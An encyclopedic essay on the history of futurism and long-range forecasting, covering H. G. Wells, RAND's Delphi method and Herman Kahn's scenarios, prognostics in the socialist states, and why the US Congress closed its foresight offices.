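# Futurists and Their Track Records: When Forecasting Has Had Influence and What Its Results Have Meant for the Profession

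## Futurists, forecasters and three meanings of success

A futurist is a person whose recognised work is to study or describe possible futures, by whatever method. Some write bestsellers, some teach in universities, and many advise ministries, armies or companies on the next ten or fifty years. Nobody needs a licence to use the title. It is unrelated to Futurism, the Italian art movement of the early twentieth century. People have always consulted oracles, but serious writing about the future is fairly recent. According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Futures Studies*, it became common only once technical change was fast enough for people to see within their own lifetimes, which happened in Europe in the eighteenth century.

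### Who counts as a futurist

The boundaries of the profession are unclear. *Futurists and their schools* (2010), an article in the journal *Futures*, applies the word "futurist" to anyone "seriously engaged in the consideration of future conditions". That includes many people who would never call themselves futurists, such as an economist who forecasts next year's inflation. The economist differs from the futurist mostly in how far ahead each looks. The same article gives futures research a planning horizon of more than ten years, and few economic forecasts reach that far. City planners do look decades ahead, but they do so to decide where a road or a reservoir should go, and their decision then helps determine what happens. Trend consultants sell companies early news of changes in taste or technology, sometimes only a season or two ahead, and some of them also call themselves futurists.

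Tournament forecasters, a newer group, give probabilities on fixed questions, such as whether a government will fall before the end of the year, and the organisers score everyone by the same rule. A person can be very good at this without ever having described a possible future at length.

Science-fiction writers are harder to separate from futurists, since a few people, including H. G. Wells and Arthur C. Clarke, have been both. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction distinguishes the two by their accountability. Novelists can speculate freely because nobody holds them to the details of an imagined world, while futurists with business or government clients have to produce work those clients will consider responsible.

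Futurists do not agree on who counts as a futurist either. Marien (2010), in *Futures-thinking and identity*, accepted "futures studies" as the best available label but denied that it is a field or a discipline.

### Forecast, scenario and foresight

A forecast is a statement about a future event or quantity that later facts can confirm or refute, often with a probability attached. Before the Chicago World's Fair of 1893, the organisers asked prominent Americans to describe the world a hundred years later. One answer was that "Each well-to-do man will have a telephone in his residence." Rejeski and Olson quote it with some admiration in their 2006 essay *Has Futurism Failed?*. The prediction has a subject and a date, so anyone alive in 1993 could check it.

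A scenario is a detailed story of one possible future, which planners use to test their plans, not to predict what will happen. They normally write several. A common method is to pick two important uncertainties, give each two possible outcomes, and write a story for each of the four combinations. An oil company might choose demand for oil (rising or flat) and supply from the Middle East (steady or interrupted), then ask how its contracts and refineries would fare in each case. Royal Dutch Shell began scenario work in the late 1960s. According to Rejeski and Olson, the exercises made the company face the possibility of an interruption, and it diversified its sources before the oil embargo of 1973–74. The scenario would not have been wrong if the embargo had never come, because the planners had not predicted one. Scenarios are therefore useful for preparing people but nearly impossible to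 mark right or wrong.

Foresight is organised work that prepares a client for several possible futures without promising to predict which will happen. It can include writing scenarios, scanning for early signs of change, surveying experts, and discussing what sort of future people want. Governments are the typical clients. Britain's national Foresight programme, for example, began in the 1990s with panels of scientists and business people who considered which technologies deserved support.

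### H. G. Wells as forerunner

Wells was a successful young novelist when he turned to forecasting. In *Anticipations* (1901, second edition 1902), he offered what he called a "sincerely intended forecast" of the new century. He deliberately dropped the story form, arguing that a story has to be definite and so leaves no room for alternatives and little for the reasoning behind them.

Wells's treatment of cities shows how he worked. He admitted that he had once assumed London's population, which had grown sevenfold in a century, would keep growing at that rate and be housed in gigantic tenements. In *Anticipations* he argued instead that the daily journey to work limits a city's size, because people will spend at most about an hour travelling each way. On foot, that gives a city a radius of four miles, and with horses six to eight. At thirty miles an hour the radius is thirty miles and the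 area more than 2,800 square miles, compared with about fifty for the walking city, because area grows with the square of speed. Wells expected transport to become faster still, and concluded that a Londoner of the year 2000 might choose a home almost anywhere in England and Wales south of Nottingham and east of Exeter.

The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction credits him with "uncanny precision" here. That is generous because, although suburbs did spread much as he described, he was forecasting what people *could* choose, and such a forecast is hard to prove wrong. Elsewhere in the book, he correctly predicted wide roads for motor vehicles only, with opposing traffic kept apart and bridges where routes cross, but he expected them too soon. He imagined thousands of miles of them in America and Germany by 1910, but Germany built most of its early autobahns in the 1930s. He was also wrong about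 flying. He expected aircraft to work, but thought it improbable that they would "ever come into play as a serious modification of transport".

In January 1902, Wells argued for a new kind of inquiry in a lecture at the Royal Institution in London, later published as *The Discovery of the Future*. He said geologists had reconstructed a past that no human had witnessed by asking what caused the rocks and fossils in front of them. He thought investigators could work forward from present causes in the same way, and that the time was near for "a systematic exploration of the future". He answered the objection that people are unpredictable by comparing them to a cartload of sand, which forms a heap of roughly predictable shape even though nobody can say where a single grain will land.

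He then raised a better objection himself, that people can persuade one another, as Napoleon did, while grains of sand cannot. If exceptional individuals can redirect a society, forecasters can make only conditional statements, of the form "if people do this, that will follow". Wells doubted that individuals matter so much. He supposed that swapping Julius Caesar, Napoleon and Robert Burns at birth would not have seriously changed the course of events. The Spectator (1902) reported that he had "boldly" defended the serious man of science as prophet.

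The lecture did not produce the new science, but people continued to associate Wells with the subject. Two decades later, the biologist J. B. S. Haldane (1923) wrote in *Daedalus*, before offering his own forecasts, that "the very mention of the future suggests him." In November 1932 Wells was still asking for the new science in a BBC talk, which is on the Foresight International website as *Wanted – Professors of Foresight*. Reuters carried news of the talk as far as New Zealand, where The Dominion headlined its report *Grim Warning*.

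### Futurology and futures studies

Later names for the field reflected the disagreement over whether the future is predictable or people can redirect it. Ossip Flechtheim, a scholar who had fled Nazi Germany, coined "futurology" in the 1940s. *The Cultural Embedding of Foreknowledge in Modern Society* (Dayé, 2021) recounts that Flechtheim believed people had a right to know what to expect, even if the knowledge frightened them. By the 1960s, the word mainly referred to efforts to create a predictive science.

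The French political theorist Bertrand de Jouvenel, by contrast, held that the future results from decisions in the present, so an investigator can at most set out the possible consequences of each choice. He called this an art of conjecture, not a science. His word for the imagined outcomes, *futuribles*, combines "futures" and "possible".

De Jouvenel's view largely prevailed, at least in the vocabulary. *The Story of Futures Studies* (Kristóf and Nováky, 2023) traces how "futurology" lost ground as practitioners came to stress several possible futures, and human choice among them, over a single prediction. The later academic name, "futures studies", is plural for this reason. Sardar (2010) defended the emphasis on plurality in *The Namesake*, and Ross Dawson's *Futurist, futurologist, foresight practitioner, visionary, foresighteer* quotes his view that any pretension to an exact study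 of the future is "both naïve and dangerous". Usage was never uniform, however. Eastern European writers spoke of "prognostics", and the French of *la prospective*.

### Accuracy, influence and livelihood

A futurist can succeed in three senses: the forecasts come true (accuracy), other people act on them (influence), or somebody pays for the work (livelihood). A futurist can easily achieve one of these without the others.

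Ivan de Bloch, a Polish banker and statistician, published a long study of future war in 1897. He forecast that the next great war would be a war of entrenchment, and from the autumn of 1914 armies on the Western Front dug in much as he had described. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction records that the military establishment ignored him. His best-remembered forecast was therefore accurate but had no influence on the soldiers who most needed it. As a banker, he did not depend on forecasting for his living.

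American fortune-tellers of the same period had the opposite experience. By the 1870s consulting them had become a craze, and Mary Kroeger, who advertised in the newspapers as Countess Habeba, built up a trade in Washington and then New York. The historian Jamie Pietruska, whose book Dayé reviews, argues from newspapers of the day that customers were sceptical of the predictions and paid for entertainment and a little hope. Similarly, Wells told the Royal Institution that everybody was foolish enough to visit London's fashionable palm-readers but nobody was foolish enough to believe in them.

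A forecast's influence can also change its accuracy. At the New York World's Fair of 1939, General Motors showed Futurama, an enormous moving model of America in 1960, full of highways and leafy suburbs. Within a year, almost 5 per cent of the population had ridden past it. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction overstates its novelty in saying that hardly anyone had imagined such a landscape before, given what Wells had written in 1901. But many visitors came away expecting it, and a country that expects highways is more likely to build them. A successful warning can instead make a forecast wrong, because people who heed it may prevent the disaster it predicted.

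### From *Anticipations* to the present

The main stages, for which Rejeski and Olson are the chief guide to the American side, are these:

- **1901:** Wells publishes *Anticipations*.
- **Early 1930s:** A committee that President Herbert Hoover appointed reports on *Recent Social Trends* as a basis for national policy.
- **1948:** RAND, a military research project, becomes an independent think tank, whose staff go on to develop scenarios and the Delphi method of questioning experts.
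- **1960s:** Former RAND staff found institutes of their own, while the Ford Foundation pays for de Jouvenel's in France.
- **1970s:** Alvin Toffler's *Future Shock* becomes a bestseller, universities open courses on the future, and Congress employs futures researchers.
- **1980:** The World Future Society draws a record attendance to its general assembly.
- **1980s and 1990s:** Official interest in the United States falls away, and in 1995 Congress closes its Office of Technology Assessment.
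- **From the 1990s:** Other countries, from Norway to Kenya, run national foresight exercises.
- **Since about 2010:** Practical foresight projects have dominated the field.

The American decline was large. Michael Marien, who edited *Future Survey*, a review of writing about the future, estimated in the mid-2000s that roughly half as many works on the subject were appearing as in the mid-1970s. But the decline was mostly in interest from governments and the public. American corporations kept buying economic forecasts and scenario exercises throughout, and people still use the title "futurist". *What Does a Futurist Do* (Inteligencia, 2026), a guide on a keynote speaker's website, describes a futurist as someone who explores possible futures and distinguishes the role from forecasting.

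Rejeski and Olson list failed prophecies among the causes of the decline, such as the "leisure society" that automation was supposed to bring. But they also list causes unrelated to the quality of the forecasts, including a political turn against government planning, the booming markets of the 1990s and the deaths of the field's best-known figures. So it is worth asking separately why a society listens to futurists in one decade and ignores them in another, and how their results, good and bad, have affected the profession.

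## How war and state planning created paid work for futurists

Wells called for a profession of foresight in 1902 and again in 1932, but nobody paid for one until after the Second World War. At first the money came largely from the United States Air Force, which had to choose weapons years before it could use them.

### Weapons that took ten years to build

During the war, scientists known as operations researchers had already helped commanders by applying ordinary scientific methods to tactics. They worked out that large convoys were safer than small ones, contrary to conventional military wisdom. By the end of the war, according to American Heritage, every unit of the US Army Air Force had its own analysis division. But these scientists mostly advised on current fighting with existing weapons.

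Peacetime planners had to look much further ahead. Boeing won the contract for the B-52 bomber in 1946 and the Air Force put it into service in 1955, so the officers who chose the design had to guess what Soviet air defences would be like a decade later. The Air Force paid RAND (short for "research and development") to help with such guesses. RAND's new tools included game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose outcome depends on what an opponent decides, and systems analysis, which compares whole packages of weapons, bases and budgets instead of one bomber with another. Its staff could also use computers to simulate a campaign many times over.

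Fear of Soviet science added to this in October 1957, when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Demand for forecasts already existed, since RAND was by then about ten years old, but technological rivalry helped make long-range planning respectable outside the armed forces. In *Analysis of the Future* (1967), Helmer, a German-born mathematician at RAND, recalled that such planning had been "in bad odor" in capitalist countries because people associated it with socialism. By 1967, he wrote, they accepted that the West could not prevail over the Communist bloc unless it planned at least as well. Helmer was promoting a planning method and is hardly a neutral witness, but Andersson (2012), in *The Great Future Debate and the Struggle for the World*, also finds that the Americans seem to have felt behind the Soviets in forecasting itself.

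RAND's own staff disagreed about how much anyone could predict. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), a history of RAND's war games, describes a dispute in the 1950s between the mathematicians' division and the social scientists' division, each of which built its own game of international politics. The mathematicians hoped to predict politics with numbers, while the social scientists thought of politics as an art and used their game to watch how people exercise judgement in a crisis. *A Fiction of Long Standing*, which compares political gaming with the Delphi method, also finds that quite different ideas of science coexisted at RAND. The Air Force was paying for several rival approaches, none of which had yet been shown to work.

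### The Delphi method, round by round

Helmer started from the problem that governments were planning schools, cities and weapons that would last fifty years, although nobody had a theory that could predict technology or politics that far ahead. Since these plans already relied on somebody's intuition, he thought planners should at least collect the intuition of experts systematically. He argued that committees do this badly because members defer to the loudest or most senior voice, drift towards the majority and dislike abandoning an opinion they have given in public.

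The Delphi method keeps experts apart and lets them argue anonymously, by questionnaire. A later RAND review dates it to the late 1940s, while the Institute for the Future's *Our Future History* dates it to the late 1950s. Its best-known early use was in Gordon and Helmer's *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964). They approached about 150 people, of whom 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Thirty-five of the 82 worked at RAND, seven more were RAND consultants, and the 40 outsiders included six Europeans. One of the six was Bertrand de Jouvenel, who soon argued that the study of the future was an art.

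The experts formed six panels, on scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons. Each panel answered four questionnaires about two months apart, and on average 14 or 15 people per panel replied each time. The science panel's rounds went like this:

1. The experts listed inventions that the world urgently needed and that seemed feasible within fifty years. Gordon and Helmer reduced the answers to 49 items.
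2. For each item, every expert divided 100 percentage points among a series of periods, the last of them "later than 2013" or never. Gordon and Helmer worked out the year by which each expert thought the item had an even chance of happening, then took the median (the middle answer) and the range that held the middle half of the answers. For reliable weather forecasts the median was 1975 and the range 1972 to 1988.
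3. They judged that the experts broadly agreed on ten items, announced the consensus and invited objections. They picked 17 of the other 39, reworded some of them, and asked for new dates. Anyone far from the majority had to give a reason.
4. They sent round the minority's reasons and asked for final dates.

Two of the items show how much the answers could change. Each cell gives the median year, with the range of the middle half of the answers in brackets.

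| Item | Second questionnaire | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical control over hereditary defects | 1993 (1982–2033) | 2000 (1989–2015) | 2000 (1990–2010) |
| Widely accepted drugs that change personality | 2050 (1984–2050) | 2000 (1980–2033) | 1983 (1980–2000) |

On heredity, the minority had argued that treatment would have to take place in the embryo, which doctors could not reach. On the drugs, it had argued that research had barely begun and that public hostility would cause delay. After reading both arguments, the other experts kept their median date for heredity and moved the one for the drugs 17 years earlier, the opposite direction from the minority's argument.

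The weapons panel gave answers that officers with budgets could use directly. Its members suggested 58 systems and kept 32, including battlefield computers and trained dolphins. For most of these, they gave one date for normal development and another for a crash programme. They expected a crash programme to at least halve the remaining wait for more than half of the systems compared.

### Does agreement mean accuracy?

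Gordon and Helmer wrote in their summary that nobody could vouch for the reliability of their Delphi forecasts, and they warned later that the panels were small and unevenly expert. But they worked as though agreement were the goal. They stopped asking about an item once the experts agreed on it, and they combined the medians into short descriptions of the world in 1984 and 2000, written as flat statements. The 1984 description includes a permanent base on the Moon. Andersson writes of Delphi that "Convergence of opinion translated into accuracy of prediction," but Gordon and Helmer did not claim this.

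Agreement among experts can reasonably be treated as evidence, because if they know different things and make different mistakes, some of the mistakes cancel out when their answers are combined. This works less well when the experts share the same sources and assumptions, and half of these experts had ties to one institution. Helmer explained that people with extreme answers had to justify them, so those without strong convictions moved closer to the median. Who moved therefore depended on how sure they were, and a confident expert may still be wrong. Dayé, who studied these experiments through archives and interviews, treats "the expert" as one of the core ideas of the Cold War, and Helmer admitted that it was far from obvious what the word should mean.

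Some of the convergence may have come from better wording rather than argument, since people can agree more on a clearer question without having learned anything about the future. The automation panel forecast when a machine would be able to understand a standard IQ test and score above 150. In 1967 Helmer used this as his model example, writing that the median moved to a much earlier date and settled on 1990, "presumably" because the experts had met convincing arguments. But in 1964 he and Gordon had used the same question to show the effect of better wording. It had originally asked about the intelligence of machines in much vaguer terms, and they had rewritten it twice between rounds.

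The experts also agreed only loosely. When the panels answered a question more than once, the range of their answers typically narrowed to five-eighths of its original width. Even then, the range on average spanned about as many years as remained until the expected date of the event. For an event that the experts expected in 2000, the middle half of the answers ran from roughly 1988 to 2024.

Direct tests of accuracy came later and were modest. In November 1965, twenty members of the business school at the University of California, Los Angeles, forecast ten economic indicators for the current quarter and for 1966. For each indicator, Helmer compared the median of all the answers with the median of those from people who rated themselves most competent. The second median was closer to the truth in about two-thirds of the twenty cases, a result that chance alone would match or beat about one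 time in ten. The test was of self-assessment over about a year, so it tells us little about whether agreement among forecasters indicates accuracy over fifty years. *The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969) reported a much larger set of experiments on group judgement, which RAND ran with Air Force money in 1968, when the Delphi forecasts had already been in circulation for four years.

Gordon and Helmer's best defence of Delphi was that planners had to rely on somebody's judgement, and that committees have most of the same faults, as well as bullying and oratory. They left open whether Delphi reached a better consensus than a round-table discussion, and claimed only that it might be cheaper and more reliable. That is a reasonable argument for trying the method, but it gives little reason to believe any particular date the method predicts.

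One panellist raised a different problem. If people react to a published forecast, the right number seems to depend on the number announced, which makes the forecaster's reasoning circular. Gordon and Helmer gave a mathematical reply. Let f(x) be the probability of an event once somebody has announced that its probability is x. A forecast is consistent when f(x) = x. Suppose that warnings of war make governments more careful, so that f(x) = 0.3 − 0.25x (the numbers are invented). Announcing a risk of 60 per cent would then reduce it to 15 per cent, but announcing 24 per cent would leave it at 24 per cent. If f changes smoothly, at least one such consistent number always exists, because the curve has to meet the line y = x somewhere. Forecasting an event that the forecast affects is therefore not logically contradictory. To find the number, however, the forecaster has to know how governments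 will react, which may be harder to predict than the event.

### Herman Kahn's scenarios

Delphi produced dates and probabilities. Military planners also needed to know in what order things might go wrong, and Herman Kahn, a physicist at RAND, became the best-known writer of scenarios, stories that laid out such sequences. *Governing the Future* (2014) traces both Delphi and the scenario to attempts after the Second World War to simulate decision-making in military settings.

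A military scenario starts from a plausible dispute and proceeds one decision at a time. In an invented example, Soviet troops close the roads to West Berlin, the Western powers send a convoy, somebody fires on it, and one side puts its bombers on alert. At each step the planner asks what each government knows, what it can do next and how the other side will interpret it. This exposes weaknesses in a plan. If the bombers need six hours' warning and get only one in the scenario, somebody has to move the bombers or improve the warning. If the war plan contains only an all-out strike, the president in the scenario has no sensible order to give.

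The Delphi panel on war shows why planners wanted such stories. Its members estimated that a major war, if one came, had a 45 per cent chance of starting with the escalation of a political crisis and a 37 per cent chance of starting with the escalation of a small war already under way. They gave only 11 per cent to inadvertence and 7 per cent to a surprise attack in calm times. By these estimates, there was an 82 per cent chance that a major war would develop through a series of decisions, which a count of enemy missiles does not describe.

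In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), Kahn continued the scenarios past the outbreak of war, asking how many people would die under different conditions and how long the survivors would need to rebuild. Many readers found this monstrous, and Andersson calls him the futurists' "bête noire". The journalist Robert Jungk accused American forecasters in general of nearly causing the clash they were predicting. The counterargument is that a government that has never thought through a crisis is more likely to blunder into war, and some futurists did write scenarios hoping to prevent one.

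In their 1964 Delphi study, Gordon and Helmer regarded proposing ways to prevent war as the panel's main task. They collected 42 proposals and called even a 20 per cent chance of a major war within 25 years "clearly intolerable". Critics were therefore unfair to this study when they similarly complained that Delphi put a probability on nuclear war without asking whether war was desirable. The panel did lean towards military remedies, ranking a build-up of Western conventional forces among the most desirable measures and unilateral American steps towards disarmament among the least.

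Kahn sometimes claimed that his exercises could do more than help people prepare. He and Irwin Mann wrote that a realistic war game might predict at least some aspects of the future quite accurately. By 1967, when he and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, he was applying the approach to whole societies, and companies such as Shell were beginning to adopt it.

### From the Air Force to civilian agencies

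Andersson describes forecasting as spreading to the civilian parts of the American government along with a method of budgeting. Under Robert McNamara, the Defense Department had begun to budget by programme, adding up what a purpose such as nuclear deterrence would cost all the services over several years. President Johnson then told the other departments to do the same. To estimate a programme's cost years ahead, a department has to decide what it expects to happen in those years. RAND's researchers moved into civilian work too. In one of Helmer's exercises, panels of experts divided an imaginary budget among possible education reforms.

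In 1964 the American Academy of Arts and Sciences asked the sociologist Daniel Bell to lead a group studying the next 25 years of American society, which became the Commission on the Year 2000. Its members included the anthropologist Margaret Mead, the political scientists Zbigniew Brzezinski and Samuel Huntington, and Kahn. Bell wanted to show policymakers which alternatives were open to them and what each would lead to, and he called this a theory of choice. He cared little about predicting dates. In 1968 he and several RAND researchers set up the Institute for the Future, which they conceived as a "civilian RAND".

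The Ford Foundation had political reasons for funding futurists in Europe. Its officers worked closely with the Congress for Cultural Freedom, an organisation of anti-communist intellectuals whose links with the CIA became public in 1967. Andersson, working from the foundation's files, concludes that de Jouvenel probably met Waldemar Nielsen of the Ford Foundation at a Congress seminar on Rhodes in 1956, and that Nielsen proposed the institute. De Jouvenel had shown no particular interest in the future until then. In 1962 he applied for money to publish essays by "great thinkers" on the future of democratic institutions, and the foundation soon sent him to Poona in India to open a second office. The foundation wanted a liberal alternative to the long-term planning that Third World governments were adopting under Marxist influence.

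De Jouvenel soon dropped the detailed country studies Ford was paying for and turned to the theory of how people can reason about the future, work that became *The Art of Conjecture*. Foundation staff complained that he had strayed from the project's purpose, and Ford did not renew the grant when it ran out in 1967. But by then his institute, Futuribles, had become the main link between American forecasters and their European colleagues.

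West Germans had their own reason to distrust planning, because East Germany had a planned economy. But in the mid-1960s, politicians of several parties came to believe that science could help them steer a fast-changing society. In 1968 a group in Berlin founded the Zentrum Berlin für Zukunftsforschung, or Berlin Center for Futures Research, under Heinz Hermann Koelle, an aerospace engineer who had worked for NASA. In *Shaping Tomorrow's World*, the historian Elke Seefried compares its first press release, which announced "a wealth of possible futures", with an article Helmer had published the year before, which spoke of "a multitude of possible futures". German futurists went on to advise the Federal Chancellery and several ministries, a role that the Institut für Zeitgeschichte's *Futures* project has studied in detail. According to Seefried, they often could not meet the hopes they raised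 among officials.

### Prognostics under one-party rule

Communist governments had already been planning for decades, and prognostics, as they called forecasting, began in the interwar period as part of the work on five-year plans. This work was risky under Stalinism. The Romanian philosopher Pavel Apostol, later a leading futurist, spent part of those years in prison. After Stalin's death in 1953, Soviet leaders dropped their objection to cybernetics, the theory of how machines, organisms and organisations regulate themselves, and came to see computers as tools for running a socialist economy. The academies of sciences in the socialist states set up prognostics sections. Soviet forecasters read their Western colleagues' work in journals and carried out their own Delphi studies.

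A one-party state could let its forecasters say a good deal about how to reach the goals the party had set. They could estimate how quickly a technology would spread and monitor economic and social indicators. The sociologist Igor Bestuzhev-Lada, who had official approval to attend international meetings, said that one concern of the field was how to get people to act decisively to create the future they desired. Andersson points out that Helmer could have written the same thing.

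In the Soviet bloc, official doctrine held that history was moving towards communism, so a forecaster who described several possible destinations was contradicting the party. An East German dictionary of 1967 therefore defined futurology as something "bourgeois scientists" did for capitalism. When Bestuzhev-Lada introduced Western futures studies to Soviet readers, he presented the debate about open futures in Marxist jargon.

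In 1966, a group under Radovan Richta at the Czechoslovak Academy of Sciences published *Civilization at the Crossroads*. They started with an approved subject, the effects of science and automation on industry, but concluded that Marxism needed rethinking to make room for individuality and creativity. During the Prague Spring of 1968, when reformers briefly led the Czechoslovak party, the book inspired citizens to form their own societies devoted to the future. Seefried recounts that after the Soviet invasion that August, the authorities punished Richta and cut prognostics back to economic forecasting.

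In 1972 the Romanian government paid for a world conference of futurists in Bucharest and kept its guests under surveillance. Two participants, Jim Dator and Eleonora Masini, told Andersson almost forty years later that a party representative had stood up to object to the "s" in "futures". Apostol, a philosopher at the Bucharest Academy of Science who helped organise the conference, did not mention this in his 1974 account. But he had already spent time in prison, so the omission is weak evidence that it didn't happen. Bestuzhev-Lada was apparently threatened with prison when he got home.

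### Two explanations of the boom

By about 1970, publishers were releasing 80 to 120 books a year on the future in English alone. Seefried attributes the field's growth to three forces. The first is the Cold War, which led Americans to create think tanks and pushed the socialist states into scientific forecasting. The second is the speed of technical change. People felt that experience was becoming a poor guide, while computers and cybernetics seemed to offer a better one. The third is the reforming and sometimes revolutionary mood of the 1960s, which drew on the economic boom, the New Left and the student movements, and led many people to believe they could choose their future.

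Andersson sees the history of futurology as above all a history of power. Forecasters at RAND and in Moscow wanted to control the future. Writers such as Jungk opposed them, believing that the future belonged to everyone and that experts working for governments and armies were taking it over. The two sides disagreed about whether the future is an object that science can investigate or something people make. In Andersson's view, this was because they disagreed about who should decide the future.

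Both historians begin with the Cold War and RAND, follow American ideas and money into Europe, and describe bitter quarrels within the field. They differ mainly in emphasis. Seefried treats technical change and the reform movements as causes in their own right, while Andersson discusses them as part of the story of control and resistance. Seefried also rejects the view, which she attributes to Andersson among others, that futures studies was a project of the social sciences. She points to the engineers and mathematicians who brought in cybernetics.

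It is hard to think of evidence that would show which explanation is right. Seefried observes that the idea of many open futures took hold only in the West and in international networks, where people were free to argue for it. This fits the view that the reform movements mattered in their own right, but it also fits Andersson's account, since the protesters she describes needed the same freedom. The Cold War and technical change are also hard to separate, because the arms race paid for many of the new machines.

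Archives are good evidence of who paid, what the funder wanted and who knew whom. Ford's files leave little doubt that an American foundation helped to create a French institute for political reasons. But Andersson and Seefried both used those files and de Jouvenel's papers, so their agreement about Futuribles is based partly on the same letters. Ford's reasons for ending the funding are harder to establish. Its staff were complaining about de Jouvenel as early as 1962, yet the foundation went on paying him for another five years. Another historian, Leena Riska-Campbell, suggests that American interest in France faded after President de Gaulle pulled out of NATO's military command in 1966. The staff's dissatisfaction and the fading interest may both have contributed.

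The surviving papers are also unrepresentative. Large foundations keep good records, while Mankind 2000, a group Jungk helped found, has lost most of its own. Historians have recovered other documents from garages and storage rooms. When Andersson wrote, Bell's papers were closed and nobody had explored the Chinese, Indian or Egyptian archives. A history based on the surviving papers will tend to overstate the funders' importance.

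The median Delphi panellist put the chance of another major war within 25 years at 25 per cent. The historian Andersson misreports this figure as the share of panellists who thought nuclear war highly probable.

Comparing countries would test the causes better than more letters from the same offices. Hoover's committee and the Soviet five-year plans both predate the Cold War, so it cannot explain why governments began to plan ahead, though it explains the military money and the methods much better. Sweden belonged to neither alliance but still began building its own futures studies between 1967 and 1972, with the Social Democrat Alva Myrdal playing a leading part. Swedish planners did not need an American military contract to become interested in the future, although by then they could borrow methods that the US Air Force had already paid for.

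## Why governments stop paying for long-range forecasts

While Sweden was building up its futures studies, civilian officials in Washington were also starting to hire futurists. In 1970 Edward Cornish, a journalist who had founded the World Future Society four years earlier, had almost used up his savings running it. According to AAI Foresight's obituary, *Edward S. Cornish (1927-2019)*, a Society member on the White House staff found him several months of paid work there, helping to write a report on national goals. Federal support for such work grew quickly over the next decade, but between 1980 and 1995 Congress closed two of the offices it had set up.

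### What Washington built in the 1970s

Congress was the first part of the government to take up long-range forecasting. By 1975 its Congressional Research Service, which answers members' questions, had a Futures Research Group with five analysts working on longer-term issues. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) studied the likely effects of new technologies, in fields from farming and alternative fuels to ageing and waste. The Congressional Budget Office projected federal spending and debt. Rejeski and Olson name these three offices as the government's most serious non-defence investments in looking ahead, and quote Cornish's 1978 remark that Congress was well ahead of everyone else in government.

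Little of this work tried to predict when events would happen, as Gordon and Helmer's panels had. A typical OTA study described a technology, set out several policies that Congress might adopt and discussed the probable effects of each, which is closer to de Jouvenel's art of conjecture.

The executive branch's main contribution was the Global 2000 Report. In 1977 President Carter asked the State Department and the White House Council on Environmental Quality to describe "probable changes in the world's population, natural resources, and environment" up to the end of the century. They published the report in 1980, shortly before Carter lost the election to Ronald Reagan. It forecast that if governments did not change their policies, the world of 2000 would be more crowded and more polluted, with 6.35 billion people and real food prices about twice as high.

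The report sold 1.5 million copies and appeared in seven foreign languages. According to Rejeski and Olson, it also "fed shredders in the Reagan White House", and one critic called it "globaloney".

### The closures of the early 1980s and 1995

The Futures Research Group disappeared in the early 1980s. The OTA lasted until 1995, when Congress stopped funding it. Its opponents suspected the office of a liberal bias and joked that it practised "technology arrestment". Congress closed the office without repealing the law that had created it, and without anyone having to show that its studies were wrong.

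The Congressional Budget Office survived, although its projections often miss by a wide margin. Members of Congress need its figures whenever they write a budget or argue about a bill's cost, but they could vote on a bill without consulting the Office of Technology Assessment.

Rejeski and Olson give five explanations for the decline of American foresight: distrust of planning, failed prophecies, the loss of leading figures, unwelcome conclusions and weak methods. Both men worked in foresight, so they had some reason to blame politicians, but they don't do so in three of the five explanations. They cite no votes or internal papers, so testing their explanations depends heavily on whether each supposed cause came before its effect.

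The loss of leading figures is a weak explanation by that test. Of the seven people named, Margaret Mead and John McHale died in 1978, Herman Kahn and Buckminster Fuller in 1983, Kenneth Boulding in 1993, Willis Harman in 1997 and Donella Meadows in 2001. Most of these deaths came too late to explain what happened to the Futures Research Group, though the losses may well have made the field duller and less visible.

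Weak methods are a poor explanation for the loss of funding because the worst embarrassments came too early, in the 1960s, as RAND's techniques spread through the government. Rejeski and Olson connect these embarrassments with the obsession with body counts during the Vietnam War, and cite the historian Hugh Thomson's observation that the country's defence needs were much easier to analyse than the ordinary problems of Philadelphia. Congress set up its own offices after all this had happened, which it would not have done if overselling had been decisive.

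The two offices that closed had not made the failed predictions that critics could cite, such as the leisure society, or the conflicting forecasts of growth and ecological catastrophe. The government's best-known forecast, the Global 2000 Report, looked twenty years ahead, so the people who discarded it in 1981 could not have known how accurate it would be. It was roughly right about population, which was a little over 6.1 billion in 2000, and wrong about food, which had become cheaper in real terms.

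Unwelcome conclusions are a better supported explanation, because two similar forecasts can be compared. Kahn's scenarios of worldwide economic growth looked just as far ahead as *The Limits to Growth*, the 1972 report that warned of collapse within a century, and readers could check neither. Anyone worried about method should have doubted both, but economists, business leaders and politicians accepted Kahn's optimism, and most of them rejected the report's warning.

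Distrust of planning is also consistent with the dates. In 1989 a former director of the Congressional Clearinghouse for the Future said that most of Reagan's people saw little need to think through future problems, since they did not expect government to do much about them. But Reagan could not have closed the Futures Research Group by himself, because it was part of the Congressional Research Service, which belongs to Congress, and Democrats held the House of Representatives throughout the 1980s. Distrust of planning explains the events of 1995 more easily. Republicans had just won both chambers on a promise of smaller government, and the OTA was part of Congress's own budget, where they could start cutting at once.

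### Reagan's lunch guests

In 1985 Reagan invited Cornish and several other leading futurists to lunch at the White House with him and Vice President Bush. AAI Foresight calls this the first time a president had brought futurists there for their advice. Cornish had been on the White House payroll in 1970, so the claim holds only for meetings with the president in person. Still, the lunch is evidence against the view that Reagan's government had no interest in futurists.

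Reagan's critics might reply that lunch with a futurist costs almost nothing and commits the host to no policy. Stronger evidence comes from the Pentagon, where an office that looked twenty or thirty years ahead kept working through all eight years of his presidency. His administration was willing to think about the distant future of the Soviet armed forces, but it disliked the idea that civilian agencies should plan the country's economy, energy or environment. A president can hold that view and still enjoy a futurist's company.

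Together, the two political explanations best account for the closures. The field's failures and exaggerations probably made its offices easier to attack and left them with fewer defenders.

### The Office of Net Assessment

The Pentagon office was the Office of Net Assessment, founded in 1973. A net assessment compares two military powers overall, including trends in their budgets, technology and alliances, to judge which is gaining and where each is vulnerable. Andrew Marshall, who had come from RAND, ran the office until 2015. He reported directly to the Pentagon's leaders so that nobody in between could soften the findings.

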